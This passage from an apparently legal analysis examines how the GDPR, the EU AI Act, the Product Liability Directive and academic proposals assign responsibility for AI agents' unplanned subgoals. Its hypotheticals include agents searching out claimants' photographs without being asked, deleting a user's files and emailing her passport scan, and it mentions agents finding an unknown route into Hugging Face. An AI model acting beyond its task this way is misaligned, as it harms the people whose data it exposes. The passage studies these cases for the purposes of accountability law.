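The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

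That computing power, measured in arithmetic operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. Suppose a specialist takes a model with 70 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it with three passes through the employer's 10,000 old travel requests, each 1,000 tokens long.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
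|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Tokens used in fine-tuning | 10,000 × 1,000 × 3 | 30 million |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 30 million | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations |

The specialist would need about 167,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. If it did not know the original model's figure and could not estimate it, the threshold would instead be a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model posed systemic risk. The specialist's training run is far below both thresholds.

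The threshold sensibly spares thousands of small companies from documenting models they barely changed, but it is a poor guide to who shaped an agent's subgoals. A short training run that rewards only fraud detection can make an agent much more likely to run intrusive searches, while a far larger run that teaches the model Portuguese may have no effect on those searches. Even above the threshold, the fine-tuner's duties would concern the model and its documentation, not the people whose data an agent later collects.

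The original model provider has wider duties if its model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated as posing such risk, and that the provider must then consider agentic use when it manages risks. The provider has these duties even if it sets no purpose for anything its customers' agents do. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary".

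### Foreseeability for the provider, purpose for the deployer

The 2026 amendments also contain a prohibition that comes close to dealing with unspecified subgoals directly. It takes effect on 2 December 2026, applies a different test to each of the two parties, and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

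A provider breaks the prohibition if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of generating the material, and a recital excludes accidental generation.

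If a clothing shop's agent is improving a catalogue photograph and, without being asked, produces an intimate image of the person in it, the shop has not broken the prohibition. The vendor has broken it if the outcome was foreseeable and repeatable and the vendor had not taken reasonable precautions. Purpose still matters for the shop, as the deployer, because it knows what it wanted, but the vendor is responsible for what its product tends to do.

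A similar rule could work for personal data, for example by prohibiting the sale of agents that foreseeably and repeatedly search for sensitive data without adequate safeguards. That would cover a vendor with no interest in the data, which the controller test often doesn't. However, neither party would be responsible for a freak result, and the existing rule applies only to two kinds of material that lawmakers could define in advance.

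### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) bases liability on whether a product was defective. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. According to one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

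An injured person therefore has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone wanted, foresaw or negligently allowed what the agent did. A court can presume some of what she has to prove if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and can presume the defect if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for the travel agent would normally be the vendor. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The component could be the language model or a fine-tuned version of it. A fine-tuner with no role under the GDPR can therefore be liable here.

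After a product is sold, liability depends on who controls it. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That exemption doesn't apply if the defect comes from software updates within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Most agent vendors update their products constantly, so they will find it hard to argue that an agent had left their control.

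The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. If the travel agent deletes the employee's family photographs to make room for boarding passes, she can claim for them. If it emails her passport scan to a stranger, she cannot claim for the invasion of privacy alone or for a purely financial loss. The profile of the customer with the boots is outside the directive unless it damages her health. The directive makes it easier to find a defendant for the unspecified subgoals that matter most in data protection, but it usually provides no claim.

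### Knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm

Some scholars would instead divide duties by what each company contributed and could have done. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe AI services as the work of several companies joined by flows of data. Each company can see only part of the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A retailer that rents an agent may know its vendor well but have never heard of the company that fine-tuned the model.

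Reed and colleagues, who draw on that work, propose allocating responsibility by each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The organisation using the agent would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also have duties. Microsoft, which funded the research, is such a supplier. The table applies the four criteria to the shoe retailer's social media searches, in the version where the fine-tuner rewarded only fraud detection.

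| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Capacity to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Set the goal and supplied the data | Can read the logs | Can stop the agent | High: remove web search |
| Vendor | Supplied the search tool | Knows what the tools can do | Can change the product | High: require approval for searches about people |
| Fine-tuner | Rewarded catching fraud at any cost | Knows what it rewarded | None after the sale | High, but only during training |
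| Model provider | Supplied general planning ability | Knows general weaknesses | Can change or withdraw the model | Moderate: changes affect every customer |

The result seems fairer than under the GDPR, where the fine-tuner has no duties. But the criteria conflict, and Reed and colleagues don't explain how to weigh them. They also observe that a party in an AI supply chain rarely has both knowledge and control. If responsibility required both, an unforeseen subgoal could leave nobody responsible, as it can under the purpose test. The capacity to prevent harm is the most promising of the four criteria because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted this particular search, only that someone could have taken a reasonable precaution against searches of that kind.

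Reed and colleagues suggest two ways to reach suppliers. A regulator can require the firms it oversees to obtain certain promises from suppliers. Britain's financial regulator does this for outsourcing, and suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. The law can also regulate suppliers directly. The British Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the supplier then has to assess its own risks and take part in tests. But many AI suppliers are foreign, and each could face overlapping and contradictory rules from dozens of national regulators.

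They propose that the agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. An authority could ask whether a competent fraud clerk would have searched for the customer's photographs, without deciding whose purpose the search served. This would work well for a single search, but it needs some adjustment for an agent that can search for every claimant in an afternoon, since a clerk who occasionally searches out of curiosity does much less harm.

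Nannini and colleagues start with what the agent can do. They advise its provider to exhaustively inventory the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, and to limit its access through controls outside the language model. This is probably the most practical response to unspecified subgoals. The vendor of a refund agent can list its tools and notice that one of them searches the web for named individuals, even though nobody can list every aim the agent might adopt.

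An inventory can't include a route nobody knows about, such as the one OpenAI's agents found into Hugging Face. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. On that view, a provider shouldn't put such an agent on the market, so nobody would have to decide afterwards who was responsible for its subgoals.

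### Why keep the purpose test

The purpose test places the main duties on a party that wants the processing and usually benefits from it. The shoe retailer saves money whenever its agent correctly rejects a claim, so it should have to justify how the agent investigates customers. A test based only on preventing harm could place the same burden on a fine-tuner that received one payment years ago, because it could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Reed and colleagues also keep the organisation that uses the agent primarily responsible.

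The GDPR test is also hard to evade by contract, because it depends on what the parties actually did. Under the AI Act, a vendor's duties depend partly on documents it writes, and a clear statement that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one can remove its duty to help a company that does so. Conduct also matters under the Commission's draft guidelines, however, because an exclusion does not count if the provider's own marketing contradicts it.

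More important for the customer with the boots, the GDPR gives her someone to write to about the profile and the photograph. Under the AI Act she can complain to an authority and, for some high-risk decisions, ask the deployer for an explanation, but the Act doesn't give her a right to access her data or have it deleted. Dividing duties by contribution wouldn't help her much either, because a court can divide compensation by percentage but can't divide the deletion of a photograph that way. The GDPR's advantage is weaker when nobody can establish who the controller is.

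A law that allocated every duty by control would still need purposes, because the limits on how much data to use and how long to keep it depend on the purpose. Without a purpose, an authority could decide that the vendor was responsible for a search but not whether the search was excessive.

Allocating duties by role or control therefore works better as an addition to the purpose test than as a replacement for it, and the AI Act already works this way. As amended in 2026, it states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions on using personal data to correct bias and to test AI in supervised "sandboxes".

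### When one company holds several layers

The regimes differ most when one company has some but not all of the roles. The table shows who would normally be responsible for an unspecified subgoal, assuming the agent is high-risk under the AI Act and the directive covers the type of damage.

| Regime | A separate company for each layer | The model provider is also the vendor | One company trains, builds and deploys |
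|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Usually the deployer; a supplier if it has its own purpose or departs far enough from instructions | The same, because a second role doesn't by itself create a purpose | That company, if the step served a purpose of its own |
| AI Act | The vendor for the system, the deployer for its use, the model provider for the model | The combined company for model and system, the deployer for its use | That company, in all three roles |
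| Product Liability Directive | The vendor, along with the maker of any component that caused the defect | The combined company | That company, even if it built the agent for its own use |
| Reed and colleagues' proposal | Mainly the deployer, with duties for each supplier according to the four criteria | Mainly the deployer, with wider duties for the combined company | That company |

In the last column, the regimes nearly always identify the same company, although under the GDPR a step that served no purpose at all could still have no controller. In the middle column, the combined company trained the model, chose its tools and can change both. Its duties grow with that control under Reed and colleagues' proposal, but it can still be just a processor under the GDPR.

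The AI Act also changes who supervises the combined company. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over an AI system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. A deployer outside the group remains under its national authority. If an employer buys a recruitment agent from such a company and the agent starts searching for candidates' photographs, the AI Office would investigate the vendor and a national authority would investigate the employer under the AI Act. A data-protection authority would still have to decide who the controller was.
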